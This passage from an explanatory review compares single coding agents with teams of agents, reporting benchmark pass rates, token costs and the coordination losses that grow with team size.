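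Much of the 4.3-point gain came from using several agents and picking the best of several attempts. With one attempt each, the first version averaged 79.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 for the same team with fixed settings. The entropy term mattered more in a text version of Hanabi, where removing it lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3. Xie and colleagues checked the condition for a single equilibrium only in that game, because the calculation takes too much computing on the larger benchmarks. None of their eleven benchmarks involves writing code, so it is unknown whether the method would prevent failures like the one in Jinja.

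### When several agents beat one

Teams seem to have an advantage on long projects with many parts. Du and colleagues ran three models on ten software projects, each with groups of related tests, and counted a group as passed only if the finished code passed every test in it.

| Arrangement | Groups passed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents who review one another's work | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
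| Eight agents, with software choosing their next actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with rules the team develops and the software enforces | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The best team passed more than twice as many groups as the single agent and used about twice as many tokens. On 47 CooperBench pairs, where the job is much smaller, their two-agent system solved 28 and a single agent using the same model solved 26. That difference is too small to show that the team is better, but the result suggests that the losses Khatua and colleagues measured are avoidable.

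*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, giving them the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Whether a team helped depended on how well its design suited the task. Mediratta and colleagues, citing later work, add that the benefit of using a team can shrink as individual agents become more capable. They also point to proof search, where large teams of agents have worked well. An agent can try one approach to a proof without disturbing the others, but agents editing the same function have to make their changes fit together.

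*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends using one agent until a task has a stage where several can explore separately. It cites an estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Xie and colleagues found the largest gains when each agent had information the others lacked, and little gain when the individual agents could not do the work.

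Larger teams are harder to coordinate even outside programming. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of joint planning for physical tasks, average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. Messages generally helped, but recovered only part of the loss from not having one planner that sees everything. Khatua and colleagues found a steeper fall on 46 coding tasks, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four. They did not test one agent on the same tasks, so some of that fall may come from having more code to get right.
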